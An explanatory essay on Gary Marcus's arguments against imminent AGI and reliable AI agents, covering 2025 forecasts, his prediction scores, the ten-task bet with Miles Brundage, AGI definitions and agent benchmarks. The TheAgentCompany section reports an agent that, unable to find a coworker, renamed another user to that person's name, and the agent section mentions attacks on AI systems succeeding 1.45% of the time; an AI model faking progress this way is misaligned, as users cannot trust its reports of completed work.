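# Gary Marcus on AI Agents and Claims of Imminent AGI

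## What AI companies forecast for 2025 and how Marcus answered

Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist, a professor emeritus at New York University and one of the best-known sceptics of generative AI. He published a monograph on language acquisition in 1992, later founded a machine learning company that Uber bought, and has testified before the US Senate. Since May 2022 he has written a newsletter, "Marcus on AI", which had 50,000 subscribers when he posted his forecasts for 2025. In 2024 and 2025 he used it to dispute predictions that AI would soon do skilled work on its own and that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was near. By AGI he means intelligence at least as flexible, general, resourceful and reliable as a human's, though the people he argued with often meant something else.

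The dispute is about large language models (LLMs), the neural networks that learn to predict text and underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT. Companies have improved them largely by scaling, which means making them larger and using more data and computing power. An AI agent uses tools such as a browser, files or code to carry out multi-step tasks for its user, whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops. An agent might look up flights, compare them, fill in the booking form and add the trip to a calendar. Marcus favours a different design, neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols, rules or programs.

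### The forecasts

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and the AI company xAI, made the boldest forecast. On 8 April 2024 he told Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, to expect AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". Musk had previously given 2029 as the date for full AGI, Morris (2024) noted in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*. Asked in the same interview about AGI, defined as AI smarter than the smartest human, Musk gave a looser answer: "probably next year, within two years" (BusinessLive, 2024). That extends the deadline into 2026, though Marcus and most others have held him to the end of 2025.

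Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was more careful. In January 2025, he wrote in *Reflections* that the first AI agents may "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". He also wrote that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it", but gave no date. Axios' *AI agents coming soon to a workplace near you* (2025) kept the "may" when quoting him, but later claims dropped it. Newport, in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, recalls that OpenAI's product chief, Kevin Weil, soon promised a ChatGPT "doing things in the real world for you", such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms, and that the forecast was then shortened to the headline-length claim that 2025 was the year of AI agents.

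In the third forecast, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the *Financial Times* in January 2025 that AI would that year become able to do the work of "a PhD student or an early degree professional in a field". The wording is as given in Marcus's mid-2025 post *AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud*. Amodei did not forecast AGI for 2025. Later in January, he wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.

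Musk was predicting something like AGI, Altman an effect on company output, and Amodei a level of ability. One of these predictions could come true without the others. For example, a model might answer questions as well as a doctoral student for a whole year without changing what any company produces.

Amodei's essay also gives the best short version of the companies' case. It starts from scaling laws, the finding that performance rises smoothly as models are trained at larger scale. In his illustration, a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Researchers also keep finding ways to get more from the same money, and Amodei guessed that these gains amounted to a factor of about four per year. In *Three Observations*, Altman described a similar trend in prices, with the cost of using a given level of AI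 falling about tenfold every 12 months.

The newest part of the case was the reasoning model, an ordinary LLM given a second stage of training by reinforcement learning. In this stage the model writes out its working on many problems, and training strengthens the working that leads to right answers. OpenAI had released the first prominent reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. Amodei argued that companies had so far spent so little on this stage that going from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains, and that spending was on its way to hundreds of millions. A model that reasoned well might also act well if it were given tools.

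This was a serious argument, and it did not depend on more text and bigger models bringing gains forever. Its weakness, as Amodei himself stated, was that the gains had appeared on "select, objectively measurable tasks" such as mathematics and competitive programming, and most office work has no set of correct answers to check against. Marcus instead criticized the 2026–2027 forecast, writing "We don't actual KNOW this" and complaining that Amodei had presented a guess with a chatbot's air of authority. That seems fair as a complaint about tone (though "most likely" is still a hedge), but it is no reason to think the guess is wrong.

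### Marcus's argument

Marcus's reasons for expecting the forecasts to fail are older than the forecasts. Put as premises, they run roughly like this:

1. LLMs imitate patterns in their training data. They do not acquire a deep understanding of what the words are about.
2. Imitation works on familiar cases and breaks down on unfamiliar ones, so LLMs are unreliable.
3. Useful agents need reliability, and so does AGI.
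4. More data and computing power improve the imitation without supplying the understanding.

If all four hold, scaling will deliver neither reliable agents nor AGI.

Marcus supports the second premise with an experiment from 1998, which he described to Hoffmann in *'Not on the Best Path'*. He trained small neural networks on the identity function, where the output equals the input, using even numbers written in binary. The networks handled some even numbers they had not been trained on but failed systematically on odd numbers. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so no training example had required a 1 in the last place, and the networks had not learned the general rule "copy the input". Marcus calls handling the new even numbers interpolation and handling the odd numbers extrapolation. He told Hoffmann that a recent paper by six Apple researchers had found essentially the same weakness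 in modern systems.

It is hard to say how far this applies to LLMs. Those networks had a single hidden layer, and an LLM's training data cover so much that only quite unusual cases are unfamiliar. One could accept everything Marcus found in 1998 and still think that a large enough training set leaves few unfamiliar cases in most paid work.

The third premise concerns agents. Marcus observes that a task of many steps offers many chances for error, and that errors eventually cause failure. By a simple calculation that is not his, if an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and one mistake ruins the task, it completes a 100-step task with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, the probability rises to about 90%, so a small improvement per step can turn a useless agent into a fairly good one. The formula also assumes that the agent never corrects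 a mistake, for example by cancelling a wrong booking. Marcus doubts that LLMs can do much to notice and correct their mistakes, since in his view they have "no concept of what it means to delete a database". His third premise therefore depends on his first more than it might seem to.

Critics have mostly disputed the fourth premise. In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander noted that Marcus had published lists of mistakes made by GPT models and that later models no longer made most of them. Alexander's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* quotes Marcus's reply that the chance of a right answer on any given example had gone up, but that he saw no reason to think "the underlying problem" had gone away. Benjamin Todd made a similar criticism in February 2025 in *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*.

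Fixing the failures on a published list does not prove that a model understands, because a company can train on the list. But if each new model fixes the last batch of failures and the diagnosis of an "underlying problem" never changes, it becomes unclear what a model would have to do to count against it. New tests that measure the error rate over many tries would help, and much of the dispute about agents has since moved toward such tests.

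Marcus also draws two conclusions, and evidence for the first does not establish the second. The first is that pure scaling has failed, the theme of *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025), where he estimated that investors had bet about half a trillion dollars on it. He made the second, stronger claim in the post on agents, writing "I seriously doubt that LLMs will ever yield the substrate we need". By January 2025 Amodei was describing a method that added reinforcement learning to the earlier approach, and a company could give up on pure scaling and still reach its goals with an LLM at the centre.

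Marcus never said that AGI or useful agents were impossible. In January 2025 he wrote that the hype about agents was right in the long term, that everyone would have them and that they would be worth trillions. But he expected them much later, not in 2025 or the two years after, "and probably not this decade, except in narrow use cases". He also expected them to come from a different approach, neurosymbolic systems with rich world models (internal representations of the things around a system and how they change). His favourite precedent is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure system, which he classes as neurosymbolic. He told Hoffmann that even this combination might only get the field part of the way.

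### Bets, predictions and scores

The day after Musk's interview, Marcus published an open letter, *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, offering to bet against the end-of-2025 forecast. An investor, Damion Hankejh, had raised the stake to $10 million.

On 1 January 2025, Marcus made 25 predictions for the year, 17 with high confidence, six with medium and two with low. The first was that AGI would not arrive in 2025. He also predicted that agents would be hyped endlessly all year but remain "far from reliable", except possibly in some very narrow uses. He expected that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks in a bet he had just made with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. He also expected models to keep making reasoning errors and hallucinating, or presenting false statements as fact, and AI to replace less than 10% of the workforce.

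In December 2025 Marcus counted 16 of the 17 high-confidence predictions as correct. The count looks plausible but is less impressive than it sounds, because nine of the 17 say that something will "continue", such as modest profits, light US regulation and copyright lawsuits. Forecasting that things will stay the same for another year is usually safe. The prediction that uses the phrase "far from reliable" gives no number, so Marcus had to judge for himself whether it was correct. The prediction about AGI deserves more credit because a prominent person had publicly said the opposite.

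Outside graders have assessed only some of these forecasts. In *2025 in AI predictions*, a review on the forum LessWrong, Taylor graded just one of Marcus's forecasts for the year, the one about the ten tasks, and marked it correct. Taylor marked Musk's forecast "mostly false", but noted that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge, and rejected Amodei's later claim that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Most of the forecasts about 2025 in the review overestimated progress, though one of Taylor's own underestimated reasoning models. Taylor warns that this pattern is partly a selection effect, because people who expect little progress seldom make striking predictions about the next year. In early 2026, Amodei told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that progress had gone roughly as he expected, with models further along in code and "beginning to do PhD and professional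 stuff", a slightly weaker claim than the one he had made to the *Financial Times*.

The sharpest disagreement is about seven predictions Marcus made in March 2024. He judged all of them "pretty much right on the money", with a possible qualification for OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model announced that December. At Marcus's request, Oliver Habryka of LessWrong wrote a critique, which scored the predictions 3.25 out of 7. Habryka inverted each prediction and asked whether the original or its opposite better described what had happened. This exposes predictions so vague that almost nothing could have falsified them.

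| Marcus's prediction for 2024 | Habryka's score | Habryka's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 10 models at the level of GPT-4 | 0.35 | There were more than 20 |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | 0 | Reasoning models were a massive advance |
| Price wars | 1 | Companies competed hard on price |
| Very little moat (lasting advantage over rivals) | 0.8 | Ambiguous, but leaning true |
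| No robust solution to hallucinations | 1 | Clearly true |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | 0 | Adoption was among the fastest for any technology |
| Modest profits, split 7 to 10 ways | 0.1 | Profits were large, and few companies shared them |

Marcus called this uncharitable. He answered that trying a product is not adopting it, and that he had chosen GPT-5 as his benchmark when almost everyone thought it was imminent. He has some support on GPT-5, because another commenter found a prediction market that in January 2024 had put the chance of a release within the year at 76%. But Marcus had written "no massive advance" and mentioned GPT-5 only in parentheses, so Habryka had reason to hold him to the main clause. Habryka allowed that a fair grader might go to four, or just possibly five.

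The largest attempt to score Marcus's claims is by a programmer who goes by davegoldblatt. *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* summarises the project, which checked 2,218 claims from 474 newsletter posts against the evidence as of March 2026. Marcus was right more often than wrong on the claims that evidence could settle, and his specific, technical claims were the most accurate. Claude and ChatGPT graded the claims and no human verified their verdicts, so the result is suggestive at most.

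In the same December 2025 post, Marcus forecast that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027 either, adding, "At this point I doubt many people would publicly disagree." Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* called imminent AGI "out of vogue", and even Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, said his timelines had grown a bit longer.

As a description of what people would say in public, though, the remark was wrong almost immediately. In Taylor's collection of forecasts made during 2025, Musk promises digital superintelligence by 2026 "for sure", and Anthropic expects AI of Nobel-laureate ability in late 2026 or early 2027. In January 2026 Amodei published a 20,000-word warning about AI's imminent risks, which Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, called a must-read. Marcus soon faced a bolder claim.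 "More and more people are claiming that AGI has already arrived", he wrote in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, citing an essay in *Nature* as the latest example. He answered that they were confusing high benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world.

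## What would count as AGI, and the ten-task bet

Whether the people announcing AGI are making the mistake Marcus accuses them of depends on what the term means. His own definition requires flexibility, generality, and "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". In *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, Marcus dates this wording to May 2023, after conversations with Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg, two of the researchers who brought the term into use. Both approved it, and Peter Voss, who probably came up with the term independently, was fine with it too. The year seems to be a mistake, because the same words appear in Marcus's open letter *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, written at the end of May 2022, and his update of 7 June that year already reports that Legg was happy with them.

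The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term "AGI" in 1997, before Legg and Goertzel did, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026). Hardly anyone noticed until he joined an online discussion around 2005, some years after Legg had suggested the term as a book title. Legg and Goertzel's approval is still decent evidence that Marcus did not invent his own standard to keep AI from passing.

The definition's main weakness is that it has no numbers. It doesn't specify which human an AI must be comparable to, or how often it must be right. Huxiu reports that GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, can work alone for 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but for only 70 minutes at 80%. Anyone judging whether Astra is as reliable as a person therefore has to choose a success rate first.

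### The definitions he rejects

OpenAI has used at least two definitions of AGI. In February 2023 it described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which Marcus finds reasonably close to his own definition. Its charter, as quoted in *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025), instead describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Marcus objects that the charter replaces a question about cognition with one about economics. He writes that one could imagine replacing every job one at a time, each with its own specialised system, and that this would not show the "General" in AGI.

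He is logically right. The charter uses the plural "systems", so a thousand narrow programs could satisfy its wording. But the case is harder to imagine than it sounds, because most jobs aren't narrow. A school secretary, for example, reads letters from parents, spots a timetable that can't work, calms an angry caller and finds a plumber when a pipe bursts. A program that did all this, on strange days as well as ordinary ones, would already have a good deal of the flexibility Marcus wants. Jobs also change, so somebody would have to keep building new programs. If people built them, they would still have that work. If an AI could build them for any job that came along, that AI would look pretty general. An economy of narrow systems is therefore possible in principle, but it probably wouldn't remove the need for general intelligence.

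The definitions also come apart in the other direction, which is a better reason to keep them separate. An AI with the mind of a capable adult and no body could not lay bricks or wash patients, and might fall short of "most" work for that reason alone. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, accordingly use another term, "Replacement AI", for systems that make human labour obsolete, physical tasks included. (In the charter's favour, outsiders can observe paid work, and a government planning for unemployment needs to know about jobs more than about cognition.)

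In late 2024 the news site *The Information* reported that Microsoft and OpenAI were considering defining AGI as $100 billion in profits. Marcus replied that iPhones achieved AGI long ago by that standard, and Hendrycks and colleagues use the same example. The figure is hard to defend as an account of intelligence, but it makes more sense as a contract term, since two companies dividing rights to a technology need a trigger that accountants can check. Huxiu reports that a fixed time period has since replaced that trigger, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, now treats AGI as more of a mission-level or spiritual concept.

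Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in October 2023 that AGI was already here. They wrote that frontier language models could perform competently at "pretty much any information task" that people can do in words and that someone can score. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis answered with counterexamples, such as models still inventing facts in biographies and making illegal moves when asked to play grandmaster-level chess.

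Agüera y Arcas has since given a better argument than the original one. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Agüera y Arcas considers a system's generality separate from how well it performs. Pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Predicting the next word across all kinds of text takes considerable knowledge of the world, so Agüera y Arcas regards language as the one task that makes the others possible. On this view, an invented fact in a biography shows that a model is bad at biography, not that it is narrow.

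It is fair to distinguish how general a system is from how well it performs, and Marcus's definition combines the two by including reliability. But the idea of AGI requires some minimum level of performance. If generality alone were enough, a program that made a hopeless attempt at every task would qualify, and nobody would call that AGI. The 2023 claim also included the word "competently", and the counterexamples were aimed at that requirement.

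In their reply to the *Nature* essay, Marcus, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro go further and argue that behaviour alone cannot establish general intelligence, because very different processes can produce the same outputs. They cite pigeons that learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including photographs the birds had never seen, without (the three argue) any capacity for abstraction or flexible reasoning. This argument is in tension with the rest of Marcus's record, because he has put his name to a scoring scheme and more than one list of tasks, all of which assess a system by its behaviour.

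### The scoring scheme

Marcus co-wrote *A Definition of AGI* with Hendrycks and 31 others. The paper defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a "well-educated adult". Its test is based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities drawn from more than a century of statistical work on test results. The paper adapts tests that psychologists give to people, groups them under ten broad abilities and gives each ability 10% of the total, with 100% meaning AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing and for mathematics, 4 out of 10 for visual processing, and zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from experience.

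The ten-ability scheme is close to Marcus's definition in spirit, but it measures something slightly different. By flexibility, Marcus means coping with what is new. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging rival definitions, notes that breadth in the scheme means covering many domains, and that a system can pass without having to transfer its skills to novel conditions. The scheme also does little to test reliability. One ability, memory retrieval, includes not making things up, and Hendrycks and colleagues advise graders to rephrase questions in case a company has trained on the test. But the scheme tests each system once, as Reynolds (2025) observes in *From Checklists to Clusters*, and one try can't show whether a system gets a task right consistently.

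Another problem is that the total is an arithmetic mean, as *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) describes it, so strength in one ability makes up for having none of another. In Reynolds's example, a system with 90% for speed and 0% for memory storage still gets nine points from the pair. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a system with 90% overall and nothing for memory storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the whole profile. A geometric mean (multiply the ten scores and take the tenth root) would give GPT-5 a total of zero. That seems too harsh, given how far users can make up for missing memory with notes and long inputs.

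### From five tasks to ten

Musk had just forecast AGI by 2029 when Marcus wrote to him in 2022. Marcus offered to bet $100,000 that in 2029 AI would still be unable to do at least three of five things, which he had worked out with Davis:

- watch a film and explain accurately what is going on
- read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text
- work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen
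- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description
- turn arbitrary published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

*Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) describes how other backers raised the pool to $500,000 within days. Musk did not answer. In June 2024 Marcus added that a single system would have to do all three.

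By the end of 2024, forecasters thought he would probably have lost. Metaculus' *Will AI be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions* and its companion questions on the same forecasting site put the chance of success before 2030 at 99% for the novel, 99% for the film and 90% for the proofs, with a 96% chance that AI would manage more than two of the five. (Several systems managing one task each would be easier than one system managing three.)

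On 30 December 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage published a harder list of ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* Brundage, who had left OpenAI that October after six years, expects fast progress. The two men kept four of the five Musk tasks and dropped the kitchen task because they did not want the bet to depend on robotics. They describe the ten as coming from two of Marcus's earlier lists, one for AGI and one for intelligence on a par with leading humans. The Pulitzer-calibre books and Nobel-calibre discoveries presumably came from the second. In *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, Marcus insists that his goalposts have not moved, which is true of his definition of AGI but not of his tests.

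Brundage wins the bet if AI systems can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, and Marcus wins otherwise. A panel of judges, whom both must accept, has broad discretion and can take months to decide. The judges assess whether each task is technically feasible at modest cost, for which Marcus and Brundage suggest $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. They should not fail a task merely because nobody has built a system for it. The bet allows some tailoring to each task but not ten completely separate systems.

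Brundage put up $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000. In an ordinary bet for money he would break even at the probability $p$ where

$$2{,}000\,p = 20{,}000\,(1-p), \qquad p = \tfrac{20}{22} \approx 91\%.$$

By this formula, Brundage appears to be at least 91% confident. But both men have pledged to donate their stakes whoever wins, and the result decides only who chooses the charities. If Brundage loses, he gives away only money he had already promised to donate, so the odds are weaker evidence of his confidence than the formula implies. Both men warn readers that the odds are no evidence of Marcus's confidence.

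In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning and Marcus 83%. At those odds, Brundage would lose about $16,000 on average if the same bet were played for money. The forecast is nearly two years old and may well have put Brundage's chances too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts with 18 months of progress and finds that almost everyone except the company leaders expected too little. It is less clear that this applies to prizewinning novels.

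### Where the ten tasks stand

AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compares Astra with tests that researchers have proposed, from Turing's imitation game to the Marcus–Brundage list. The society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI, prepared the report after Brockman and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, both said that AGI was here. The report found no generally accepted test of AGI and very uneven scores for Astra, which got 97.6% on the hardest tier of the research-mathematics benchmark FrontierMath but 41.4% on AutomationBench.

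None of that settles the bet, because no panel has judged any of the ten tasks. The table gives the nearest evidence for each task and what remains untested under the bet's rules.

| Task | Nearest evidence by late 2026 | Not yet tested |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists | GPT-5 got 4 out of 10 for visual processing in 2025 (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Newer models on whole films, without reviews to draw on |
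| 2. Answer questions about a new novel | AI could "perhaps" pass by the end of 2025 (Taylor) | Reliability over many new novels |
| 3. Write short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality | Marcus still counted made-up facts as a gap in September 2026 | Error rate over many lives |
| 4. Master the basics of almost any new video game within hours | Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, depending on the software around it (AGI Society) | Ordinary commercial games |
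| 5. Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases | None of the headline Astra scores that AGI Society lists is for briefs | The whole task |
| 6. Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Agents now write much longer programs | "Bug-free", and working from a non-expert's description |
| 7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books | Goertzel, who uses Astra, finds that it lacks a creative spark (Musser) | The whole task |
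| 8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Only general impressions like Goertzel's | The whole task |
| 9. Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | An unreleased OpenAI model produced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, which outside experts had still to check in September 2026 (AGI Society) | Whether mathematics counts, and how little human help is little enough |
| 10. Turn published proofs into checkable form | OpenAI used Astra to do this for the proposed Navier–Stokes proof (AGI Society) | Twenty papers from different fields, all correct |

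Marcus's count is lower than this evidence suggests. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) put the number of tasks solved at "approximately zero". A day later, on the evening of Astra's release, he wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded on any of the ten. This is correct if we count only tests that somebody has held and judged. But the bet is about what is feasible, and by that standard tasks 2 and 10 look close to done, with task 4 not far behind.

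The outcome of the bet depends heavily on how strict the judges are. Tasks 3, 5 and 6 all forbid mistakes of some kind, but the terms do not say over how many attempts. Only task 10 has a set number of attempts. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about that task, the plan changed to testing a system on 20 papers whose proofs rest on results already in formal libraries, and requiring it to succeed on all 20. A system that handled each paper with 95% probability would pass with probability $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%, and it would need nearly 97% per paper for an even chance. The judges would also have to decide what counts as a separate system. AGI Society points out that one OpenAI model produced the proposed Navier–Stokes proof and a different one, Astra, formalised it, so the two results can't both count for Astra.

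A reader commenting under the bet pointed out that few people could do any of tasks 7 to 9 and told Marcus he had probably got a good deal. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* also objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. Marcus and Brundage acknowledged the difficulty in the terms, which describe four of the tasks as ones that "push to the limits of the most proficient humans". The terms let Brundage miss two of the ten tasks, but he still needs at least one of tasks 7 to 9 because there are only seven others.

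The better answer is that Marcus and Brundage agree that eight out of ten would be "strong evidence" of generality, but never say that a lower score would show its absence. A system that did tasks 1 to 6 and task 10 perfectly but wrote mediocre novels would lose Brundage the bet, even though it outdid nearly every human on the list. It might well be AGI by Marcus's own definition, or by the one about well-educated adults that he co-signed. A win for Marcus might therefore show only that AI can't yet write a great book.

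That matters because Marcus has begun to use the list the other way round. AGI Society notes that he cited the ten tasks in his answer to Huang. He also made a stronger point, that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". That criticism doesn't apply to Forrester, a consultancy, which published its criteria in August 2025, a year before Astra. But the first stage of AGI on Forrester's scale is a system that works "within a specific domain under close supervision", which doesn't seem general.

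## Whether AI agents do reliable work

It is easier to check whether agents finish the jobs their users give them than to agree on a definition of AGI. Marcus assessed agents in *AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud*, with five months of 2025 left. He granted that all the big companies had released agents, but said that, to his knowledge, none was reliable, except maybe in very narrow uses. His evidence varies in strength, from a benchmark that took about 3,000 hours to build to a complaint on Reddit.

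### The evidence in the "dud" post

Marcus cited the benchmark TheAgentCompany, which he knew through a *Futurism* article, for failure rates of 70% "on some tasks". In *TheAgentCompany*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2024) simulated a small software company with its own sites for code, documents, project plans and chat, and wrote 175 tasks for its staff. A language model played the coworkers, whom the agent could message with questions. A task counted as complete only if the agent passed every checkpoint. The best agent, which ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3%, so it failed about 70% of the whole set, a worse result than the one Marcus cited. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 8.6%.

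The agents did better at software engineering than at administration or finance, although most people would find the software tasks harder. Some failures were silly. On many tasks, the agent got stuck at a welcome message that it only had to close. One agent could not find the person it was supposed to question, so it gave another user that person's name. Xu and colleagues could not afford to test human professionals, so it is unclear how many of the 175 tasks a new employee would complete. However, they chose fairly straightforward tasks so that programs could check the results.

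Penrose, a New York research team, had models close a real software company's books each month for a year of records, and compared their balances with a certified accountant's. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025) quotes the results. After the first month the strongest models were typically within 1% of the accountant, but later the balances were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. Twelve monthly errors of 1% in the same direction would add up to only about 12%, so the models seem to have got worse over the year. They sometimes recorded transactions before understanding the source data, struggled to undo the mistakes and eventually gave up trying. The test covered only one company's books, and Marcus notes that OpenAI released its ChatGPT agent afterwards.

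Marcus also cites a public security competition in which attacks on even the most secure system succeeded 1.45% of the time. The competition measured resistance to deliberate attacks, and a system with this flaw might still do excellent everyday work. But Marcus is right that the rate is bad, because attackers can try again. At 1.45% per attempt, an attacker has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 48 independent attempts.

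Most of the rest of the evidence is anecdotal. Marcus quotes an AI enthusiast who could not find a use for ChatGPT agent, and a reader commented under the post that it had produced a "mangled document" instead of a report. Lazzaro (2025) reports in *Some AI agent customers say reality doesn't match the hype* that Manus, a Chinese app billed as a general agent, had disappointed its early users in much the same way. These stories show that agents fail, but not how often. Lazzaro also describes slightly stronger evidence, a survey by the research firm CB Insights of over 40 businesses that used agents, in which nearly half named reliability as a problem. The sample is small, and a "problem" could be minor or severe.

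### Whether errors compound

Marcus's explanation for these failures is that errors add up over the steps of a task, and at least one of the people building agents has made the same argument. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, compared the effect to compound interest, in a remark that Lazzaro reports. With a 1% error rate and 5,000 steps, he said, it becomes "random" whether the answer is right. (If a single error were fatal, the chance would be practically zero.)

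Suppose that an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, that the steps are independent and that one uncorrected mistake ruins the task. It then finishes a 20-step task with probability $0.95^{20}$, or 36%. Now suppose it notices and repairs four in five of its mistakes. Only 1% of steps still go wrong for good, and it finishes the task with probability $0.99^{20}$, or 82%. In general, if $e$ is the error rate per step, $c$ the share of errors that the agent corrects and $n$ the number of steps, then

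$$P(\text{success}) = \bigl(1 - e(1-c)\bigr)^n.$$

With $e$ at 5%, this gives:

| Share of errors corrected | Success per step | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| Four in five | 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 19 in 20 | 99.75% | 95% | 78% |

An agent that corrects four in five of its errors can do a task five times as long as one that corrects none, with about the same chance of success (37% for 100 steps, against 36% for 20). But an agent that still misses some errors will almost certainly fail if the task is long enough.

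This is why the dispute is about $c$, since hardly anyone denies that models make mistakes at individual steps. Marcus doubts that an LLM, lacking understanding, can repair many of them. But if the model writes a faulty program, a compiler or a test will often flag the fault, regardless of what the model understands. If it books a payment to the wrong account, the mistake may go unnoticed until somebody checks. The value of $c$ therefore depends on the job as well as on the model, and Marcus's argument is strongest for jobs like bookkeeping.

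There is also some evidence that agents don't fail in the way the formula assumes. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, runs an agent six times on each of its tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives results for GPT-5 on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every run were a coin flip, only about 3% of tasks would have the same result all six times. Much of GPT-5's unreliability therefore came from tasks it could not do, rather than from chance errors accumulating over many steps. This helps users who can learn which tasks to hand over, but retrying the others won't work.

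### Coding pulls away

By the end of 2025, the forecast that agents would join the workforce had failed for most office work, and Newport agreed with Marcus on that. He described ChatGPT agent spending 14 minutes trying and failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. Marcus told him that the companies were "building clumsy tools on top of clumsy tools", and Newport added that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, preferred to speak of the "Decade of the Agent". But Newport made an exception for programming, where he thought Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex had become impressively good at multi-step work. He complained that nobody had built their equivalent for other jobs. Marcus had allowed for exceptions in "very narrow use cases", but programming seems too broad to count as one.

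AI agents could complete longer tasks in 2026 than in 2025, by METR's main measure, the time horizon. This measure is based on how long human experts take to complete each task. METR fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time, then finds the task length at which that chance is 50% or 80%. A 12-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take human experts 12 hours, and the agent may finish them much sooner. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) records METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Thirteen months later, Huxiu reported figures for GPT-6 Astra of 12 hours at 50% and 70 minutes at 80%.

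If those numbers are comparable, the 50% horizon grew about fivefold and the 80% horizon not quite threefold. That would mean agents' ability to do harder tasks was improving faster than their reliability, which would support Marcus's position. METR expects the trend at higher success rates to resemble the one at 50%, but it publishes no figure for 99% because measuring it would require many more very short tasks.

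The comparison is weak evidence, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks taking people anywhere from two to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for an AI. GPT-5's 25 minutes falls in that range, where a small change in skill moves the horizon a lot. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The claim that horizons are growing exponentially is therefore fairly safe, and more reliable than any single horizon estimate.

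By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new tasks included designing new AI evaluations, and that METR staff judged none of the models' designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

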